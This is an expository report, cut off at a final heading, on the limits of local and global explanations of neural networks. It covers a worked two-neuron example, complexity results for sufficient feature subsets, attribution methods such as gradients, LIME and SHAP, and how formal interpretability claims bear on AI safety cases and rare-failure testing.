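# Global behaviour of deep neural networks and the limits of explaining single inputs and single neurons

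## Local and global explanations of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the form of the function, and a training procedure then tunes the numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Such networks recognise faces, score loan applications and write text, but even the engineers cannot work out how they do this just by reading the numbers. The field of interpretability tries to explain it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand. The field has lagged behind the networks themselves, leaving what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

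Most existing explanations of neural networks cover one decision, one unit inside the network, or one narrow skill. These are usually called *local* explanations, while a *global* explanation has to hold for the whole network. Both words have more than one meaning in the literature. A local explanation can be entirely correct and still leave open how the network behaves overall, even when the network has only two hidden neurons.

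### The parts of a network

The network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each an independent random number spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ therefore computes $|x_1 - x_2|$, the distance between its inputs. If $x_1$ is 0.7 and $x_2$ is 0.2, the first term is 0.5, the second is 0, and the output is 0.5. Swapping the inputs gives the same output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the same identity, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, to study how small networks compute.

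Each of the two terms is a *neuron*: a unit that multiplies every incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function such as ReLU. The number that comes out is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons sit in *layers*, and each layer takes the activations of the previous one as its input. In the notation of Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ has the activation

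$$a_i^{(\ell)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{j,i}^{(\ell-1)} a_j^{(\ell-1)} + b_i^{(\ell)}\Big),$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $b$ for the bias and $\sigma$ for the fixed function. The example has one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, with two neurons in it. Neuron $h_1$ has weights 1 and −1 on the two inputs, $h_2$ has weights −1 and 1, and both biases are zero. The output neuron adds the two activations with a weight of 1 each and applies no ReLU. A hidden neuron is active on an input if the sum inside its ReLU is above zero, and otherwise inactive. At the point (0.7, 0.2), $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not.

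A *feature* is a property that a network represents internally. An *input feature*, by contrast, is a property of the input, such as a loan applicant's income. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the basic units of a network's representation, which cannot be split into simpler independent factors. They find broad support for the idea that a feature is usually a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. There are exceptions, though, and some language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

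In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Suppose a network stores two non-negative quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. As long as at most one of them is nonzero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$. When both are nonzero, each distorts the recovered value of the other, which researchers call interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recovering two features from one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all of the variation in both, while every linear readout misses at least half. Superposition is one proposed reason why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats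 and for pictures of cars.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. To test such a claim, they use *ablation*: they replace a unit's activation with another value and observe how the output changes. The simplest method is to set the activation to zero, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that this can push a network far outside its normal range of operation and cause damage that has little to do with the unit's role. In the example network, ablating $h_2$ changes nothing when $x_1$ is the larger input, and sets the output to zero when $x_2$ is larger.

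### One input, one unit, one task

In the most common sense, a local explanation gives the reason for the network's output on one input, and perhaps on inputs close to it. Many such explanations are *attributions*, which score how much each input feature contributed to the output. A saliency map, for instance, shades the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the label. Another attribution is the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. At (0.7, 0.2) the gradient of the example network is (1, −1), so a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output by the same amount and a small increase in $x_2$ lowers it. A gradient describes the network only near one point, and the network may behave differently elsewhere.

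An explanation can also be local to one part of the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a "unit" as any part that has its own meaning and whose activation is a single number. Units include neurons, channels in image networks, directions across several neurons, and features that an auxiliary network has extracted from a layer. The description "This neuron is active inside quotation marks" makes a claim about one unit on every possible input, but leaves out all the other units. Kolárik and colleagues object that analysis at this level fails to capture global properties and the dependencies between units.

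Research on circuits is usually local in another way, because it focuses on one narrow task. Bereska and Gavves list circuits in language models for completing a sentence with the right person's name, identifying the greater of two numbers, and answering multiple-choice questions. Such a circuit covers many inputs and many units, but the inputs are all instances of the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* defines a circuit as a sparse subset of components or connections that, when left intact, recovers much of the model's performance on a target task, under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an explanation of why a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not automatically explain how it answers factual questions, writes code or refuses unsafe requests.

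The example network also has a circuit of this sort. If the task consists of the inputs with $x_1 \geq x_2$, the circuit is $h_1$ and its connections, and ablating $h_2$ does not reduce performance. On the other half of the inputs, the same circuit always outputs zero.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, treat "local" as a comparison. One explanation is local relative to another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. Newton's law of gravitation, with the masses and distances filled in, explains the attraction between every pair of planets, while a version restricted to the Earth explains only the pairs that include the Earth. Their machine learning example is a network that computes $|x|$. For positive inputs, the rule reduces to $f(x) = x$, which is simpler and correct but does not cover negative inputs. On this view, a circuit for one task is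 more global than a saliency map and more local than an account of the whole network. That seems right, and it means that calling an explanation "global" is nearly uninformative unless we specify which inputs it covers.

### The formal definitions

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) define the dependence on inputs precisely in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*. They trained networks to predict which of two recipes a person prefers, then used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to find short theories that imitate the networks. Their definitions are not specific to recipes.

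Let $f: X \to Y$ be the function that the network computes, and let $\mathcal{T}$ be a class of candidate models, such as rule lists. The error $L(T, f, A)$ measures how badly a candidate $T$ matches $f$ on a region $A$ of the inputs. The complexity $\Omega(T)$ might be the number of rules in $T$ or the depth of a tree. Then $T$ is an *approximation* of $f$ on $A$ if its error is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the lowest error that the class allows:

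$$L(T, f, A) \leq \inf_{T' \in \mathcal{T}} L(T', f, A) + \varepsilon.$$

It is an *explanation* of $f$ on $A$ if, in addition, $\Omega(T) \leq \kappa$ for some fixed limit $\kappa$.

Global and local explanations differ only in the choice of $A$. For a global explanation, $A$ is a task-relevant region $X_{\text{rel}}$, such as all the inputs on which people intend to use the network. For a local explanation at an input $x^*$, $A$ is the ball $B_r(x^*) = \{x \in X : d(x, x^*) \leq r\}$ of inputs within distance $r$ of $x^*$.

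In the example network, $X_{\text{rel}}$ is the unit square $[0,1]^2$. Take $x^* = (0.7, 0.2)$ and the candidate explanation $T = x_1 - x_2$. This formula matches the network exactly wherever $x_1 \geq x_2$, so it is a local explanation with zero error for any radius up to about 0.35, the distance from $x^*$ to the diagonal of the square. Over the whole square, its mean squared error is 1/3, six times the error of 1/18 from always predicting the network's average output, 1/3.

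The definitions only require an approximation to be nearly as good as the best model in its class, so if every model in the class is poor, the best of them still qualifies. Among linear formulas, the constant 1/3 is the best fit to the example network over the square. It therefore counts as a global explanation even with $\varepsilon = 0$, although it doesn't show how the output depends on either input. Fossemò and colleagues evidently want more, since they informally describe an explanation as a simple model with high *fidelity*, meaning that its outputs stay close to the network's. The formal condition doesn't guarantee high fidelity, so a global claim should include a numerical measure of it.

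The definitions also do not require an explanation to describe what happens inside the network. The formula $\max(x_1, x_2) - \min(x_1, x_2)$ reproduces the example network's output exactly, although neither hidden neuron computes a maximum or a minimum. An explanation has a separate property, *mechanistic faithfulness*, if it describes the computation that the network performs.

### Is a description of one neuron local or global?

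Definitions that sort explanations by input region do not cover locality inside the network, and surveys disagree about whether an explanation of a single neuron is local or global. Zhang and colleagues define their scale from local to global in terms of the input space, so they give a picture of the pattern to which one hidden neuron is most sensitive as a typical global explanation. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has an explicit category of neuron-level global explanations. Bereska and Gavves instead define locality as the scope of the analysis, from individual neurons up to entire architectures, and label the same kind of neuron picture local.

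Both conventions are coherent. Here, an account of a single unit counts as local, whatever range of inputs it holds for. A *global explanation* is an account of the whole network over a stated set of inputs, called its *domain*. This report uses these definitions because its subject is how whole networks behave, and under the other convention a correct description of a single neuron could count as a global explanation. A circuit for one task falls between local and global, and it's best to name the task along with the circuit.

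### Why research settled on local explanations

Local explanations take much less computation than global ones. Computing the gradient at one input takes a single backward pass through the network, a routine operation in training. Methods such as LIME take somewhat more, because they choose a measure of distance between inputs and fit a simple model, perhaps a short linear formula, to the network's behaviour near the input. Rules that hold everywhere are much harder to search for. A rule can require a yes-or-no input feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so $n$ features give on the order of $3^n$ combinations, as Zhang and colleagues calculate. With 20 features, there are about 3.5 billion.

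But the local question is sometimes harder than the global one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare local and global versions of the same question. They call a set of input features sufficient for a given input if fixing those features at their current values determines the network's decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input. Suppose the example network answers "yes" when its inputs differ by more than one half. If $x_1$ is exactly 0.5, the answer is "no" for every $x_2$, so $x_1$ alone is sufficient at that point. Neither input alone is sufficient at every point, so a globally sufficient set must contain both. Bassan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, the smallest sufficient set for a neural network is harder to find locally than globally,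 while for linear models it is harder to find globally. They also show that there is only one minimal globally sufficient set, but there can be exponentially many minimal locally sufficient sets.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) report a similar reversal for a probabilistic version of the problem. They score a set of input features by the probability that two inputs with the same values on those features receive the same decision. The local score fixes one of the two inputs, and the global score averages the local score over random inputs. Maximising the local score is highly intractable for neural networks. But when the input features are independent and take finitely many values, their algorithm can, with high probability, get as close as desired to the best global score using only queries to the network. Its running time is polynomial in the number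 of input features as long as the set stays small.

These results qualify the claim that local explanations take little computation more than they change the overall picture. Fast local methods are approximate and come without guarantees. Provable explanations take a lot of computation even around a single input, and Kolárik and colleagues developed their own method because earlier ones could not handle realistic deep networks. The global explanations are also rather uninformative. A globally sufficient set for the example network shows that both inputs matter but not how they affect the output.

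Another advantage of local explanations is that people can check them by hand. If a method picks out certain pixels as decisive, anyone can alter those pixels and see whether the label changes. Early research on the inside of networks took a similar approach. Barez and colleagues recount that in the mid-2010s, researchers inspected units and filters one at a time. They found edge detectors in the early layers of image networks, and neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research in which people could handle only about four or five interacting variables at once, and the reasons for one decision can often fit within that limit.

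Local explanations are also useful to the person a decision affects. Koriche and Bounia imagine a model that rejects a loan applicant because their income is below its threshold, although they have little debt relative to income. The applicant needs to know about the income and has little use for knowing how the model treats everyone else. According to Wan and colleagues, clinicians typically want explanations of individual diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues point to European data protection law, which lets people contest certain automated decisions about them. People can hardly do this if nobody knows how the network reached its decision.

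An engineer or regulator who has to judge the lending model as a whole needs to know how it makes decisions in general. Income may explain this rejection but still be a poor guide to the model's other decisions if those depend on income and debt in combination, as Koriche and Bounia point out about their own example. Collecting explanations for more applicants, one at a time, does not obviously solve this problem.

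### What the two neurons leave out

In the example network, the activation of $h_1$ is the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, or zero if it doesn't. The activation of $h_2$ is the amount by which $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, or zero if it doesn't. These descriptions of the two hidden neurons are complete and exact for every input, which is rarely true of descriptions of neurons in large networks.

Now change one number, the weight from $h_2$ to the output.

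| Weight from $h_2$ to the output | Function computed | Output at (0.7, 0.2) | Output at (0.2, 0.7) | Gradient at (0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | $\lvert x_1 - x_2 \rvert$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| 0 | $\max\{x_1 - x_2, 0\}$ | 0.5 | 0 | (1, −1) |
| −1 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | (1, −1) |

The descriptions of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are identical for all three networks, so a reader cannot tell from them which of the three functions a network computes. Only the original network computes the distance between the inputs regardless of which is larger.

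The gradient at (0.7, 0.2) is also the same in every row, so it does not distinguish the rows either. On half of the square, the output of the original network falls as $x_1$ increases. For example, the gradient at (0.2, 0.7) is (−1, 1). Someone who saw only the gradient at (0.7, 0.2) might conclude that the output rises with $x_1$ everywhere. Gradients at more points would help if each were recorded with its location, because the average gradient over the square is zero for both inputs.

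Deriving the global fact from the parts requires a short argument about how they combine. Away from the diagonal, exactly one of the two neurons is active. Both output weights are 1, so the output is $x_1 - x_2$ when $h_1$ is active and $x_2 - x_1$ when $h_2$ is active. On the diagonal, both neurons give zero. The output is therefore the distance between the inputs everywhere on the square.

In this example, the global fact follows in a few lines from the two neuron descriptions and the two output weights. Much of the work on the inside of networks rests on the hope that something similar will happen in large networks. But the example has only six weights, while AlexNet, an image network from 2012, has about 62 million parameters. A full list of its connections would just reproduce the network and far exceed any limit $\kappa$ that a human reader could use.

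## Deciding what a global claim must cover

A readable description of a large network must leave out most of it, so anyone who wants a global explanation must first decide what it should cover. They have to choose a domain, an output to explain, how much error to tolerate, and whether the claim is about the average input, most inputs or every input. The same explanation can be right under one set of choices and wrong under another.

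In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) call a circuit "input-robust" if its output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output at every point in a stated region, such as all images that differ only slightly from one in a given set. They require this at every point because circuits that match a network on sampled images can stop matching it after a tiny change to those images.

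The domain of a language model could be every possible string of text, the prompts that users send, or only requests for medical advice. Every possible string includes gibberish and prompts that attackers write to provoke bad behaviour. A claim about every input needs only the set of inputs, but a claim about average or most inputs also needs a probability distribution, because it depends on how often each input occurs.

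The choice of output matters too. For the version of the example network that answers "yes" when its inputs differ by more than one half, the explanation "it always answers no" is right for three quarters of the square, but it would be useless as an explanation of the distance itself.

Let $e(x)$ be the difference between the explanation's output and the network's output at the input $x$. The three kinds of claim are then:

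| Claim about | Condition |
|---|---|
| the average input | $\mathbb{E}[e(x)] \leq \varepsilon$ |
| most inputs | $\Pr[e(x) > \varepsilon] \leq p$ |
| every input | $e(x) \leq \varepsilon$ for all $x$ in the domain |

An explanation that is off by 0.01 everywhere has the same average error as one that is exact on 99% of inputs and off by 1 on the rest. With a tolerance of 0.05, the first holds for every input, while the second holds for only 99% of them.

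Rare exceptions barely affect the average. Suppose a second network gives the same yes-or-no answers as the first, except that it also answers "yes" whenever both inputs are above 0.999. The statement "this network never answers yes when its inputs are within one half of each other" is then false, although it fails only on those inputs, which make up one millionth of the square.

### Claims that a model never does something

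"The model never does X" is a claim about every input, so a single counterexample refutes it, however rare. Establishing it requires ruling out X even on inputs that nobody has thought of. This makes it the hardest kind of global claim to support, and it is also the kind that safety arguments most often need.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Developers of a weak AI model can argue that it is unable to cause serious harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts this "inability" argument with a "trustworthiness" argument, in which developers accept that the system could cause harm but argue that it won't. If one harmful action would be a disaster, good behaviour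 on average is not enough to support a trustworthiness argument.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to rely on a weaker claim. They consider a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Its developers train it through debates in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. The developers aim to show that the agent gives bad outputs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, and that errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes. To limit the damage, they run the agent in an offline data centre, which they reset after a fixed period such as 12 hours. They also restrict its questions to AI research and exclude value judgements.

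This replaces "never" with "rarely, and where it does little harm". Buhl and colleagues call such a setting low-stakes. In a high-stakes setting, where a few actions could be catastrophic, the developers would need a claim about the worst case. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for the low-stakes setting.

### What random tests can rule out

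Suppose a model fails on one query in a million, and testers draw 10,000 queries at random from the same source as users' queries. The chance that they see no failures is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99.$$

So about 99% of the time, the testers find no failures. If users send a billion queries, about 1,000 of those queries will produce failures. These quantities are realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

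A test run without failures puts an upper bound on the plausible failure rate. If the failure rate is $p$, $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. So if $n$ tests produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most roughly $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such test runs would include a failure.

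| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a billion queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Even at the rate in the last row, the chance of at least one failure in a billion queries is about 63%. The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones and that the testers recognise every failure they see.

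Jones and colleagues use a small test set to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to cause a failure. For each test query, they estimate the probability $p$ that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which is often small but above zero even when the model nearly always refuses. They convert $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score in the larger set.

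Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method can be sensitive to which queries are in the test set, which may be too small to reveal the most extreme cases. If a failure depends on one specific trigger phrase that no test query resembles, the test results may show no trend to extrapolate.

More sampling lowers the bound but never brings it to zero. When a domain is too large to test exhaustively, a claim about every input needs a proof or another argument that covers the untested inputs. This is one reason to want an explanation of how the network works as well as a record of what it did.

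### Sufficient subsets of input features

For sufficient subsets, the sets of input features that settle a network's decision, researchers have worked out how hard it is to make a claim about every input compared with a claim about one. Let $S$ be a set of input features, and let $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ be the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and all the others from $z$. Then $S$ is sufficient at $x$ if

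$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

It is globally sufficient if this holds for every $x$ as well.

The function $x_1$ AND $x_2$ outputs 1 only if both features are 1. At (0,1), $x_1$ alone determines the output, which is 0 whatever $x_2$ is. At (1,1), neither feature determines the output alone, so a subset that is sufficient at every input must contain both. The table lists the minimal sufficient subsets at each input, along with the minimal *contrastive* subsets, which are sets of features that can be changed to get a different output.

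| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient subsets | Minimal contrastive subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | $\{x_1\}$ or $\{x_2\}$ | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ |
| (0,1) | 0 | $\{x_1\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ |
| (1,0) | 0 | $\{x_2\}$ | $\{x_2\}$ |
| (1,1) | 1 | $\{x_1, x_2\}$ | $\{x_1\}$ or $\{x_2\}$ |

Bassan and colleagues prove a duality between local and global explanations. A subset of input features is globally sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive subset of every input. If it had no feature in common with one of them, changing features outside it could change the output. In the table, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are both contrastive subsets, so a globally sufficient subset must include both $x_1$ and $x_2$. In principle, a complete collection of local explanations determines the global one, but that collection may be enormous.

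The duality also holds with the roles swapped, so a globally contrastive subset, which can change the output from any starting input, must overlap every local sufficient subset.

There is only one minimal globally sufficient subset because, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both globally sufficient, so is their overlap. If two inputs $x$ and $z$ agree on the overlap, there is a third input $w$ that agrees with $x$ on $S_1$ and with $z$ on $S_2$. Because $S_1$ is sufficient, $f(w) = f(x)$, and because $S_2$ is sufficient, $f(w) = f(z)$. So any two inputs that agree on the overlap get the same output, which means the overlap is globally sufficient.

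A single decision can have many equally small local explanations. Suppose a function of 20 yes-or-no features outputs 1 when at least 10 of them are on. If all 20 are on, any 10 form a minimal sufficient subset, so there are 184,756 such explanations.

### When the local problem is harder

Uniqueness explains why the smallest sufficient subset for a neural network is harder to find locally than globally. The local results in the table below come from earlier work, and Bassan and colleagues added the global ones.

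| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

A polynomial-time method's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists. They expect $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems to be harder still, because these would remain hard even for a computer that could answer any coNP question in one step.

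In a linear model, each input feature contributes its value times its weight. To explain the decision on a single input, one can rank the features by how much they secure the decision and keep the top ones until the rest can no longer reverse it. A global explanation has to account for every combination of values, and Bassan and colleagues show that this is as hard as deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total (the subset-sum problem).

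For a neural network, even checking whether one subset is sufficient is coNP-complete, both locally and globally. Finding the smallest sufficient subset locally may mean checking exponentially many candidates. Globally, a program can start from all $n$ input features and try removing them one at a time, which takes $n$ checks. It reaches the smallest subset in any order, because only one sufficient subset has no features left that can be removed. For decision trees, each global check is fast because it only requires comparing pairs of leaves.

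The global problem for neural networks is still intractable in the worst case, and whether the local or the global version is harder depends on the question. Two runs of a network are enough to determine whether changing one yes-or-no feature would alter its decision on one input, but determining whether the change would alter the decision on every input is coNP-complete.

Whether global explanation is easier than local explanation also depends on what counts as an explanation. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, look for conditions that guarantee a particular decision. In one of their examples, a bank's model approves every applicant who has stable employment and whose debt status equals their credit history, with both coded as 0 or 1. Checking such a condition is easy for linear models, but coNP-complete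 for neural networks and for binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees. In the framework of Bassan and colleagues, by contrast, checking whether a subset of features is globally sufficient is hard for linear models and easy for binary decision diagrams.

### Allowing some exceptions

Strict global sufficiency often requires nearly all the input features, since one unusual input is enough to make a feature relevant. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a more tolerant version, which is a claim about the average input. They score a subset as Koriche and Bounia do, by how often two inputs that agree on it get the same decision, with one input fixed for the local score and both random for the global one. For $x_1$ AND $x_2$, with all four inputs equally likely, the scores are:

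| Features in the subset | Local score at (0,1) | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Adding $x_2$ to the empty subset lowers the local score from 3/4 to 1/2, because knowing that $x_2$ is 1 makes an output of 0 less likely. The global score never falls when the subset grows, so a program that keeps removing features until no single removal is acceptable always ends at a minimal subset. In the local case, the same program can stop before reaching one. However, the minimal global subset is no longer guaranteed to be unique. If the required global score is 0.7, either input alone is enough.

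*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, by Koriche and Bounia, reports that the smallest global subset of features can be approximated but the smallest local one cannot. Koriche and Bounia credit this result to Bassan, Huang and Katz, whose paper contains the proofs. The proofs cover neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, with a fixed dataset and independent input features. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the feature that raises the score most, finds a global subset whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. The constant depends on the dataset and on how strongly the features interact. For the local problem, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one point.

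Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space, and that greedy selection can miss interactions. They tested greedy selection on functions that depend on whether an even or odd number of features in a hidden group are on. Knowing only part of the group gives no information about the output, so a greedy method has nothing to guide its choices. Greedy selection found the best subset in 7 of the 120 runs where the hidden group had at least two features, while their own method found it in all 130 of its runs.

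The gap was smaller for networks trained on nine real datasets, where their method reached the optimum in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy one in 211. Their method took between 4 and 41 minutes to select five features on the datasets they report in detail, while greedy selection took a fraction of a second. Their method also assumes that the input features are independent, which is often false of real data.

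### Ten functions with the same explanation

A sufficient subset doesn't show how the network uses the features in it, so very different functions can have the same sufficient subset. Of the 16 functions that take two yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output, ten depend on both inputs, including AND, OR and "exactly one of the two". For all ten, the only minimal globally sufficient subset is $\{x_1, x_2\}$.

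The tolerant version has the same limitation. For a network that classifies tic-tac-toe boards, Koriche and Bounia found that the best three features were whether X holds the centre, the top-left corner and the bottom-left corner. Two random boards that agree on all three still get different labels about a third of the time. The list also omits the rule that a player needs three in a row to win.

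For a language model, the input features might be the words at each position in the prompt. Changing the word at almost any position could change the output for some prompt, so a strict globally sufficient subset would probably contain every position, whatever the model had learned.

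## Adding up explanations of single inputs

Attributions are more detailed than sufficient subsets because they give every input feature a number, but those numbers apply to only one input. To describe the whole network, one can compute attributions for thousands of inputs and combine them. How well this works depends on what the numbers mean and how one combines them.

### Scoring a single input

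Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe how to turn a gradient into a list of contributions. One picks a reference input $\tilde{x}$ near the input $x$ and gives input feature $i$ the score

$$R_i = [\nabla f(\tilde{x})]_i \,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

The score is large if the feature differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. In deep networks, however, gradients are noisy. When Samek and colleagues fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient changed much faster than the prediction. A method called Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input:

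$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 [\nabla f(\tilde{x} + t(x - \tilde{x}))]_i \, dt.$$

LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier. It makes variations of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out random patches of a photograph, and runs the classifier on each one. It then fits a linear formula $g$ to the results by minimising

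$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z'$ records which words or patches remain in the variation $z$, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for variations closer to the original. A cap on the number of nonzero coefficients in $g$ keeps the explanation short.

The result depends on how quickly the weights fall off. If we fit a linear function to the example network using only points close to (0.7, 0.2), the slopes are 1 and −1. If we weight all points in the square equally, both slopes are zero.

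Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, a player's share is the average amount that the player adds on joining, over all the orders in which the team could assemble. For a model with $d$ input features, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq [d] \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v_{S \cup \{i\}} - v_S\big).$$

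Here $v_S$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the others take random values from the data. SHAP, the popular adaptation of Shapley values to machine learning, most often uses this version. The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so 30 features require evaluating more than a billion subsets in all. Computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), and practical software approximates them by sampling.

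For the example network at (0.7, 0.2), the average output is 1/3 with neither input fixed, 0.29 with only $x_1$ fixed, 0.34 with only $x_2$ fixed, and 0.5 with both fixed. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.29 - 0.333) + (0.5 - 0.34)\big] \approx 0.06.$$

The methods give these scores at the same point:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
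| Integrated Gradients, reference (0, 0) | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The scores for $x_2$ differ even in sign, although all of them are calculated correctly. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny increase in $x_2$, while the Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output. Here, a positive Shapley value for $x_2$ does not mean that raising $x_2$ raises the output.

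### What averages lose

The gradient of the example network averages to (0, 0), because it is (1, −1) on half of the square and (−1, 1) on the other half. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation and gives (1, 1), but it discards the signs. Each of the other functions in this table shares at least one of these two averages with the example network:

| Function | Average gradient | Average absolute gradient | Distinct gradients |
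|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x_1 - x_2 \rvert$ (the example network) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |
| $\lvert x_1 + x_2 - 1 \rvert$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Any constant | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Someone who knew both averages could not tell whether the network measures the distance between its inputs or how far their sum is from 1. Shapley values do not distinguish these possibilities either. For both inputs, their average is zero and their average absolute value is about 0.11.

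Scientists nevertheless often average absolute Shapley values to rank input features, then drop the lowest-ranked ones. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a function can depend on a feature even when this average is exactly zero. In the paper's counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane and the function clearly varies with $x_1$, yet the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero at every point of the ring. The calculation combines the $x_1$ of one data point with the $x_2$ of another, which often produces points off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values at those points so that the Shapley value of $x_1$ would be zero everywhere on the ring.

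Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the scores, so that the average also covers these unnatural combinations. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is zero at every such combination exactly when the function ignores the feature on all of them. A small average absolute value on the shuffled data then implies that dropping the feature has little effect. This guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most widely used approximation.

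Feature rankings are less reliable. If two input features are near copies of each other, networks trained on the same data may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, with such features, no ranking can be at once faithful, complete and stable across trained models.

### Choosing a few examples to read

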